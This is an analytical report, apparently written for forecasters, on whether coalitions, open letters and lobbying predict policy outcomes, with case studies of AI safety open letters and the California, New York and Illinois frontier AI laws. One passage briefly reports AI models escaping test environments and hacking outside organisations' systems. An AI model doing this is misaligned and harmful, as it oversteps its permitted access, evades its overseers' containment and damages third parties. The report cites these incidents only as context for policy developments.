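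Selection can also make coalitions look weaker than they are. The 1997 study found that groups see more benefit in an alliance when they face strong organised opposition, so a large coalition may be a sign of a difficult fight. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) argue that building a coalition is a sign of weakness, and note that most studies of coalitions find no effect on policy success or a negative one. Pritoni and colleagues found that 11 of 12 tests supported the idea that weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions, but so did 5 of 7 tests of the opposite idea, that stronger groups are more likely to join. The raw correlation between support and passage could therefore overstate or understate influence.

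### Using a correlation without knowing its cause

An advocate deciding whether to recruit more supporters needs to know whether those supporters would change the outcome, while a forecaster only needs to know how often bills with similar support pass.

Suppose a legislature considers 1,000 bills, and letters have no effect on any of them. Its leaders favour 100 of the bills, and 60% of those pass. Of the other 900, 5% pass. Groups like to back bills that leaders favour, so 60 of the favoured bills and 40 of the others have long lists of supporters. Of these 100 bills with long lists, 38 pass (36 favoured and 2 others). Overall, 10.5% of bills pass, so a forecaster who sees a long list should raise the estimate to 38%, even though the letters have no effect.

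Forecasting from long lists stops working if advocates start to collect names because forecasters count them. They have reason to, since a higher forecast could attract donors, reporters or other supporters. Suppose they gather long lists for 200 more of the bills that leaders don't favour, and ten of those pass, as they would have anyway. Then 48 of the 300 bills with long lists pass, or 16%, and a forecast that stays at 38% is far too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up.

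Whether letters help bills pass matters to forecasters once advocates start sending more letters because forecasters count them. If letters do change outcomes, the extra ones would help some bills pass, and the correlation between letters and passage would weaken less than if letters only followed bills that were already likely to pass. Signals that advocates can't easily produce are safer, such as a sponsor on the right committee or an endorsement from an organisation that usually opposes similar bills.

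### The timing trap

Bills also gain support as they advance. In California, a bill that reaches four hearings gives organisations four occasions to write, compared with one for a bill that dies after its first hearing. Lobbyists respond to legislative activity too. In *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), the number of hearings Congress held on an issue area helped explain how many lobbyists worked on it.

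Lobbying continues after a bill passes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You 2014) matched 174 contested House bills that became law between 2001 and 2010 to the lobbying reports that mentioned them, producing 76,641 bill-report pairs. At least 37% of the pairs recorded lobbying after Congress's final vote, and at least 70% after the first House floor vote. These are minimums because the reports don't give exact dates, and the study counted a report covering the same period as a vote as coming before it.

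Organisations keep lobbying after a bill passes because agencies still have to write the detailed rules. CME Group and IntercontinentalExchange, two large exchange companies, strongly opposed the Dodd-Frank financial reform bill, then fought each other over its limits on trading positions after it passed. A forecaster who took their later lobbying reports as support for the bill would have been wrong about their stance and used information from after the outcome.

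Bills that fail can't attract lobbying over how to implement them, so a count of every lobbying report that mentions a bill will be higher for laws than for failed bills partly because the laws passed. The figures cover only laws, so they don't show how large this gap is. The bias can also go the other way, as it probably did in the lobbying counts for the California climate bills.

The table shows how the timing trap affects a forecasting model. All the numbers are invented.

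| What happened to the bill (invented data) | Bills | Letters at first hearing | Final number of letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in its first committee | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Died later | 25 | 6 | 14 |
| Became law | 15 | 6 | 30 |

A model trained on the final letter counts would learn that bills with at least 20 letters pass and all others fail. This rule is right about all 100 bills, for a perfect Brier score of 0. But at the first hearing no bill has more than six letters, so the model gives every bill a 0% chance. It is still 85% accurate because most bills fail, but it misses all 15 laws and its Brier score is 0.15. Forecasting the 15% base rate for every bill would score better, at about 0.128.

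A model trained on the letters at the first hearing would do better than either. It would give bills with six letters a 37.5% chance, since 15 of those 40 became law, and bills with five letters a 0% chance. Its score would be about 0.094. The early letters contain some information in this example, but far less than the final numbers suggest.

The model trained on final numbers would also be easy to manipulate. If a campaign gathered 25 letters before a bill's first hearing, the model would give the bill a 100% chance of success.

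A forecaster should compare bills at the same stage, using only what was public then, and include the bills that failed. This is difficult with datasets such as MapLight's, which keep only the latest positions.

### What happens when researchers choose whom to lobby

Lobbyists often contact legislators who already agree with them. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random which legislators the lobbyists contact, so if those legislators end up more supportive than the others, the lobbying is probably the reason.

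Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four such experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists who worked on real bills and budget items. The first took place in a Republican-controlled Southern legislature with few staff, and the other three in a Northern one with high salaries and year-round sessions. In each, the lobbyist gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers checked which legislators then publicly supported the proposal.

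| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Public support measured | Given information | Not given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 13.5% | 16.3% |
| May 2016 | College's in-house lobbyist, by email | Tweeting for higher education funding | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| January 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting for higher education funding | 2.4% | 3.4% |
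| March 2018 | Trade association president, by email | Tweeting for student aid | 0% | 0% |

Legislators who got the information were never more supportive, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lobbying the same legislators two years in a row didn't help either.

The veterans' experiment also tested whether the messenger mattered. A nonpartisan staffer who worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to a different random group of legislators, who cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but their data support this only weakly, because the staffer's group happened to get more than its share of two popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the staffer's estimated effect fell from about ten percentage points to four, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect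 could easily be zero. An earlier experiment by Zelizer with the same staffer provides stronger evidence. In that experiment, policy information made legislators 60% more likely to support a bill.

Lobbying could still work despite these results. Lobbyists contacted legislators after the text was mostly final, and nine of the sixteen veterans' bills became law, so some legislators may have needed no persuading. Three of the experiments measured tweets, which few legislators posted. In the last one, no legislator tweeted, so it provides very little evidence.

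The Northern experiments also left out some of the most powerful legislators. In May 2016 the lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching certain party leaders, so the researchers couldn't randomly assign them. The 2018 experiment excluded chamber leaders and key committee leaders. If lobbying works mainly by getting bills onto the agenda, as the records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin suggest, these experiments left out the legislators it influences.

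Other experiments suggest that legislators respond more to voters. In one by Yan that Camp and colleagues cite, a phone call from an interest group's staffer didn't make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) found that legislators who got at least one constituent's call asking them to support a bill were 11% to 12% more likely to support it. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals in 2008. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with opinion there.

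The setting of a meeting may also matter. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* describes an experiment in California in which a lobbying firm asked a random third of legislators to meet in their offices, asked another third to meet in a restaurant, and didn't contact the rest. Legislators lobbied in a restaurant were over 25 percentage points more likely to support the policy publicly than those in either other group.

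Camp and colleagues report the effect as 12 points. The figures may differ because the larger one covers only legislators who had the meeting, while the smaller one covers everyone the firm invited. A replication would be useful because one of the researchers is a partner in a lobbying firm. The restaurant meetings worked best on legislators who were already close to the group's position, so the lobbyists may have been getting allies to speak up rather than changing minds.

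None of these experiments assigned a whole coalition to a bill at random, so they can't show how much a coalition raises a bill's chance of passing. The closest is a health policy simulation with congressional staff in LaPira's *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013), which varied whether a credible coalition backed an issue and whether the argument for it rested on evidence or on values. Staff gave higher priority to issues that credible coalitions supported. Evidence-based arguments helped only with staff who used a "noncompensatory" strategy, meaning they ruled out options that failed on one important point instead of weighing strengths against weaknesses.

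LaPira's dissertation, *Is it who says it, or what they say?*, gives a reason why the messenger could matter so much. Its theory is that legislators who specialise in a subject care more about the argument, while others use the group behind it as a shortcut. If this is right, the names on a letter about AI will matter most to members and staff who know little about AI, and a forecaster would learn more from whether those people trust the signatories than from how many signed. But the simulation measured which issues staff would put first, and staff can prioritise an issue without any bill on it becoming law.

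## Have public letters on AI got what they asked for?

None of the six letters in the table below had won its main demand by the end of September 2026. Senators, a British prime minister and a member of Congress responded to some of them, so letters may still help determine which problems officials work on. That effect is hard to isolate because most of the letters appeared when officials were already paying attention to AI.

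Unlike position letters in California, most open letters on AI don't name a bill, so a grader has to decide what would count as success. The grades here cover only each letter's main demand, and only binding law counts as adoption.

| Letter | Main demand | Signatures | Who signed | Grade at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, or governments make them | 31,810 (August 2026) | AI researchers, executives, general public | Not adopted: no lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium |
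| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Over 350 at launch | AI scientists, heads of AI labs, public figures | Not adopted: it names no measure, and governments replied with a non-binding declaration |
| British artists' letter, May 2025 | AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they use | Over 400 | Musicians, writers, actors | Not adopted: the law only makes ministers report on the subject |
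| Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026 | Over 200 | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, AI lab staff | Not adopted, with three months left |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 on the institute's list of letters (August 2026); 71,390 on the statement's own page | Scientists, religious leaders, celebrities, general public | Not adopted: sponsors had only just unveiled a US bill |
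| AI company staff letter, July 2026 | The US supports an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | 1,171 (29 July 2026) | Employees of AI companies | Not adopted: the White House obtained voluntary commitments on other matters |

### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out the same month as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers. A year later Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote that AI companies had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024, in *The Pause Letter*).

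The letter also made a longer list of requests, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and liability for harm. Some of these did better. Aguirre points to President Biden's executive order on AI safety tests, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. Of the three, only the AI Act is binding law, and the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Across the whole list, the letter could be called partly adopted, but some of that success would have come without it.

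The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated purpose is to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts take them seriously. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Congressman Ted Lieu. A forecaster couldn't write resolution criteria for it because it doesn't ask anyone to do anything specific.

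The superintelligence statement does ask for something, but its supporters describe the request in different ways. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. It also quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, as saying that the proposal is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A licensing law might therefore meet the request as Russell describes it but not as Tegmark does.

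The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence shouldn't be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the other 95% may include people with no opinion and people who want quite different rules.

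The British artists had the most specific demand. In May 2025, more than 400 of them, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, asked Prime Minister Keir Starmer to accept an amendment to a data bill from Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords. The Lords passed versions of it several times, and the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it each time. The bill became law in June without the amendment, but it requires ministers to publish a report on AI and copyright. The Lords had already backed similar changes from Kidron in January, so the letter probably wasn't the reason they supported the amendment in May.

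The call for red lines on AI set a deadline. Its signers included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. In mid-September 2026, global cooperation on AI still looked unlikely before a major incident, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

### Weaker wording attracts more powerful signers

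The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for much less than the pause letter. It asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace "automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it.

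The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording made this support possible, because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed now or taking a position on how likely AI is to kill everyone. The newsletter quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the letter plays down the danger. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity.

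Both are probably right about the trade-off. Organisers who want eminent signers have to write something those people will agree to, so the number and rank of the signers partly measure how easy a text is to agree with. It is also harder to tell whether a vague request has been met. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, took the letter's argument seriously and wrote a report on it, but noted that "pacing" could cover many policies. A government research grant or a working group with China might count.

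### Did the letters set the agenda?

Officials have mentioned the letters. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI answered a question about the pause letter by saying that its framing was wrong and that safety standards mattered more. After the extinction statement came out on 30 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said his government was looking at it very carefully, and a week later he announced the summit that produced the 28-country declaration.

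Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. All three executives then signed the extinction statement. The companies had the prime minister's attention before it was published, so he might well have held a summit without it. The extinction statement may have made the subject easier for him to raise in public, which was its stated purpose.

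The July 2026 letter has the clearest official endorsement. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey backed it by name in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from his office. Before endorsing it, he cited incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. He also called for mandatory rules, which the letter doesn't request.

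Those incidents, rather than the letter, could explain the attention. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached another company's systems (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities. In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which opens with the hacking and calls it a "warning shot".

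The two most recent letters give a rough test of the idea that events get officials' attention and letters give them something to cite. The superintelligence statement had over fifty times as many signatures as the staff letter, even by the lower count, and a much wider range of signers, but no comparable incident came just before it. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill eleven months after the statement, following the incidents of summer 2026. The staff letter won a congressman's support within a week. This pattern fits the idea, but two cases can't settle the matter, and the staff letter also had insiders and a milder request in its favour.

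Attention also doesn't decide which remedy officials choose. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. When a reporter asked President Trump about this the next day, he said he wanted to keep America's lead over China and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

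On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both endorsed the July letter. AI safety had reached the president about two months after the letter, but the result was self-regulation, without the international effort that the staff had requested.

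### Individuals and organisations

Political science research on letters of support counts organisations. An organisation that signs usually needs internal approval, speaks for members or customers, and may have staff who can follow up with legislators. A person who signs an open letter normally commits only themselves. The personal comments on the July letter's page carry a notice that they don't necessarily represent any company's views.

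On 29 July, the July letter had the support of 1,171 individuals but only two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The California estimate of at least 1% higher odds per organisation gives absurd results when applied to people. The 1,134 signatures from the first day would multiply the odds by about 80,000, turning a one-in-a-thousand chance into a near certainty.

The measured breadth of a list also depends on how its signers are grouped. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, counted 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. By the formula for the effective number of types, these signers are as concentrated as if they were split equally among 2.6 employers. Grouped by type of organisation, they all work for AI companies, so the effective number is 1 and diversity is zero. The names were striking because the signers worked for the companies that a slowdown would restrict,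 which a diversity index doesn't measure.

Trask also divided the number of signers at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These shares are rough but more informative than the totals. A letter that anyone in the world can sign has no comparable staff count to divide by, so it's hard to say whether 31,810 signatures is a lot.

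Signature totals for open letters also depend on when they are counted. By Willison's count, the July letter grew from 1,134 signatures to 1,324 in under a week. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 of the original signers were anonymous, so legislators couldn't check who they were or where they lived. The superintelligence total may include organisations as well as people, because the campaign's sharing page, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, invites both to sign.

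*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is closer to what legislative committees count. Its signers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The teachers' union has well over a million members but appears as one logo. A forecaster could sort the signers by type and calculate the list's breadth, but the declaration is a statement of principles, so there is still no bill to apply the result to.

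Open letters list only supporters, not the people who refused to sign or the companies lobbying against the letters' demands, so forecasters can't use them to calculate net support.

### Why six letters don't give a success rate

Six failures out of six do not show that open letters never work. Even if the six were a random sample, the results would be consistent with a success rate as high as 39%, because six letters that each had a 39% chance of success would all fail about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

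The six letters were chosen for their fame, so they aren't a random sample. Famous letters tend to ask for large changes, which rarely become law within a few years. The letters also aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute organised two of them, and at least five of the first twenty people listed on the July 2026 letter had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Many other letters could have been included. The institute's site lists a 2024 appeal to world leaders with 2,672 signatures and a 2023 letter with the youth group Encode Justice that asked for three specific US policies. More than 200 people took part in a 2026 Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Letters from European companies about the EU AI Act would also belong in the sample, as would letters opposing a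 federal moratorium on state AI laws from state officials, who had the advantage of defending the status quo.

To estimate the success rate reliably, researchers would have to collect letters as they appear, including obscure ones, and record each demand and a deadline for meeting it before they know the outcome. To tell whether the letters made any difference, they would also have to track similar demands that nobody wrote a letter about.

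## Which state AI safety bills became law, and who stood behind them?

State bills are easier to grade than open letters because each has a text, recorded votes and a final outcome. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for developers of frontier AI since 2025. The governor's position seems to distinguish these laws from vetoed bills better than the size or breadth of the coalitions does, but few bills have advanced far enough to test this.

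The best comparison is between two California bills by State Senator Scott Wiener, both on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

### Two bills by the same author

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

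Legislators tightened SB 1047 before weakening it. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed an exemption that let developers certify, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities, and made outside audits mandatory from 2028. On 15 August, after hearing from industry, Wiener dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury, as Bustamante recounts in a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the bill texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the start of the audits moved from 2028 to 2026.

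Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents these changes as a response to companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so this is a supporter's account. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the changes it had proposed.

In spring 2025, SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to that version, and the Senate passed it 37–0. In the summer, Wiener added safety duties for large developers, including audits from 2030, and opponents appeared. On 5 September, a week before the final votes, he cut the audits and much else.

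| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted version made public | Required, and published with redactions allowed |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
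| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Checks by cloud companies on customers | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, ten times the limit in SB 53.

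### The two lists of supporters

Committee staff listed the organisations on each side of both bills. The table sorts the June 2024 list for SB 1047 and the September 2025 list from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) into the same six types. Some classifications are judgement calls. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI counts as an AI safety group, though it is part of a university. "Oppose unless amended" counts as opposition, and the three entries for the advocacy group Encode count as one.

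| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 14 | 20 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 |
| Children's, parents' and youth groups | 0 | 12 |
| Privacy, civic and other advocacy groups | 3 | 9 |
| Unions | 1 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 2 |
| **All supporters** | 39 | 54 |
| **All opponents** | 21 | 9 |
| Net support | 18 | 45 |
| Diversity | 0.60 | 0.76 |
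| Effective number of types | 2.5 | 4.2 |

SB 53 did better on every measure. By Do's estimates for California bills, 27 more net supporters would multiply the odds of passing both chambers by between 1.3 and 2.2, and the extra diversity would add another 3% or 4%. But Do's model predicts only whether a bill passes both chambers, and both bills did, so it can't explain why the governor treated them differently.

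The votes on the two bills were also more alike than the lists suggest. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 and SB 53 by 59–7. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes by 30–9 for SB 1047 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), 29–8 for SB 53. The Assembly vote still mattered, because SB 1047 fell six votes short of the 54 needed there to override a veto.

All nine opponents of SB 53 had also opposed SB 1047, either outright or unless it was amended. SB 1047's other twelve opponents, including associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and manufacturers, weren't on the SB 53 list. Four of the nine, among them the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, softened from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended", while the Business Software Alliance hardened its position. Every opponent of either bill was a business or a business group.

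The supporters changed far more. Only ten of SB 1047's 39 supporters are clearly on SB 53's list. Most of the companies that supported SB 1047 were startups and venture funds, such as Elicit and Mythos Ventures, that its rules would not have covered. Fewer companies supported SB 53, but one was Anthropic, which would have to comply with it. A simple count of supporters gives Anthropic the same weight as a small investment fund.

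### Two days can change a list

A bill's lists of supporters and opponents change over time. Between April and June 2024, SB 1047 went from 41 supporters and 9 opponents to 39 supporters and 21 opponents, so its net support fell from 32 to 18. A forecaster who used only the April lists would have missed most of the opponents listed in June.

On 9 September 2025, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified 48 supporters and 8 opponents of SB 53. Its list included the California Democratic Party but not Anthropic, while the Assembly committee's list two days later included Anthropic but not the party.

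Many organisations had also endorsed an earlier version of the bill. In a joint letter dated 7 August, Encode (2025) and its allies supported the 17 July version, which still included audits. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes. The floor analysis printed a letter praising the Attorney General's power to redefine which companies the bill covered, although Wiener had already removed that power.

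### Why did Newsom veto one and sign the other?

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was narrower. It required companies to describe their safety practices and follow their own plans, while SB 1047 could have stopped them from releasing a model. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, thanked Wiener for the September amendments and asked for more.

Narrowing a bill isn't always enough to get it signed. Wiener had also cut back SB 1047, and Newsom still vetoed it. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) stressed most that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 didn't fix this problem. It kept the same computing threshold and added one for revenue. The trade groups pointed this out, quoting a warning against company-size thresholds from the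 expert group that Newsom had appointed, but he signed the bill anyway. A forecaster who used the veto message as a checklist would have underestimated SB 53's chances.

Company positions also shifted. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it wasn't certain. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk also backed the bill, calling it a "tough call". OpenAI opposed it, arguing in a letter to Wiener that federal policy would be better than a patchwork of state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) quotes the letter and Wiener's reply that he would welcome a strong federal law but expected an uphill fight. A year later, Anthropic urged legislators to pass SB 53, contrasting the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

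That endorsement probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the September cuts. Anthropic appeared on the list only after those cuts, so it may have supported the bill because the text was narrower. In 2024, conditional support from Anthropic and a public endorsement from Musk were not enough for a bill to become law.

Vetoing SB 53 would also have meant rejecting much of what Newsom's own experts had advised. He convened the expert group in September 2024, after his earlier veto, to help California develop what he called workable guardrails, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Its leaders included the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It didn't endorse any bill, but SB 53's sponsors matched each recommendation to a clause in theirs.

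The match wasn't perfect, since the report also emphasised independent evaluation and Wiener dropped the audits. Still, the expert group seems to have been the best public clue to what Newsom would accept. He had never opposed regulating AI in general. In his veto message, he said he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days and agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Even CalChamber (2024), in its statement thanking him for the veto, expected more work on AI standards the following year.

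On balance, the change in Newsom's position best explains the two outcomes. The narrower text mattered mainly because it brought the bill closer to what he would sign, and company support probably mattered least on its own. This ranking is a judgement, since all three factors changed within the same twelve months and two bills are too few to separate their effects.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul got New York's RAISE Act changed without vetoing it. Both chambers passed the bill in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to write safety plans, but it gave them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

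The industry opposed the RAISE Act so strongly that a political committee funded by AI investors made the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target in a congressional race. The bill still became law, though the opposition may have helped to reduce the fines. As with the Pentagon's AI committee, a forecasting question about whether the bill would pass would have had a different answer from one about whether a particular demand, such as the $10 million fines, would survive.

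Illinois went further than either state. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 on 22 May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and the House also passed it. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes broad support in the legislature. Governor Pritzker had already said he planned to sign the bill, and did so on 6 July.

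According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Wiener had dropped a similar requirement in California ten months earlier. An audit requirement could therefore pass, though it had been impossible, or at least too risky, for Wiener's bill in September 2025. Newsom himself signed two laws on independent AI audits in 2026.

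Otherwise the Illinois law follows the earlier ones closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, with similar definitions and thresholds in all three states. Illinois also strengthened internal reporting by whistleblowers and barred its cities from making their own AI rules. A company that already complies with California's law has less reason to fight a similar one elsewhere, so the third law was probably easier to pass than the first. Dougherty describes the aim as a national standard that states create together. The three laws are therefore not independent cases for forecasting.

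### Bills that stalled, failed or lost ground

Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2024 and another in 2025, but the House never voted on either after Governor Ned Lamont objected. Lamont could therefore block a bill without vetoing it, which a study that counts only vetoes would miss. In 2026 he signed a different AI bill, SB 5, although industry groups had asked him to veto it.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it but told legislators that he had reservations. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

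Virginia's HB 2094 resembled the Colorado law. Democrats, who had narrow majorities in both chambers, passed it in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, arguing that it would burden startups.

These cases and California's "No Robo Bosses" bill make eight bills that reached a governor.

| Bill | Governor's decision | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Signed, May 2024 | Legislators later postponed it |
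| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Newsom convened an expert group |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed, March 2025 | Youngkin objected to the burden on startups |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Wiener cut audits shortly before the final votes |
| California "No Robo Bosses" | Vetoed, October 2025 | Newsom signed a different version in 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Hochul obtained lower fines |
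| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Pritzker had said he would sign |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed, 2026 | Industry groups had asked for a veto |

### Which signal sorts the cases?

Of the two Wiener bills, the one with more net support became law. But both bills had many more supporters than opponents, so a rule that predicts passage on that basis would have been wrong about the other. Breadth has the same problem, because SB 1047 failed with a diversity score of 0.60, higher than most scores in Do's data. With only two bills, any signal that differs between them has a 50% chance of matching the outcomes by luck.

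The governor's stance is a better predictor, but partly because it is so close to the outcome. It is useful only if the governor reveals it early, as Pritzker did. In September 2024, less than two weeks before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom said publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect on open-source AI. Polis, however, signed despite his reservations. A governor's record on earlier bills is a poor substitute for a statement about the current one, since Newsom and Lamont both blocked AI bills before signing later ones.

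Eight bills are too few to establish much. Five became law and three didn't, and there are 56 ways to pick three bills out of eight, so a worthless signal that marked three at random would have a 1 in 56 chance of sorting all eight correctly. But a researcher could try many signals, such as the sponsor's party, the month, the number of unions or the size of the fines. With twenty worthless and unrelated signals, the chance that at least one would sort all the bills correctly is about 30%.

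The set is also biased towards explanations that centre on the governor, because it includes only bills that reached a governor's desk. Most AI bills fail much earlier, often in committee, where the breadth of a bill's support and the opposition to it seem to matter more. A fair test of those signals would need supporter lists, recorded on the day of the first hearing, for the AI bills that never got a floor vote.

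## What happened to federal preemption of state AI laws?

Technology companies have asked Congress since 2025 to preempt, or override, state AI laws, but it hadn't done so by the end of November 2026. President Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted through an executive order. Meanwhile, the leading House bill was changing to let stricter state laws stand. A forecaster who predicted no change would have been right about Congress each time, but could easily have missed the executive order.

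### Ten years without state AI laws

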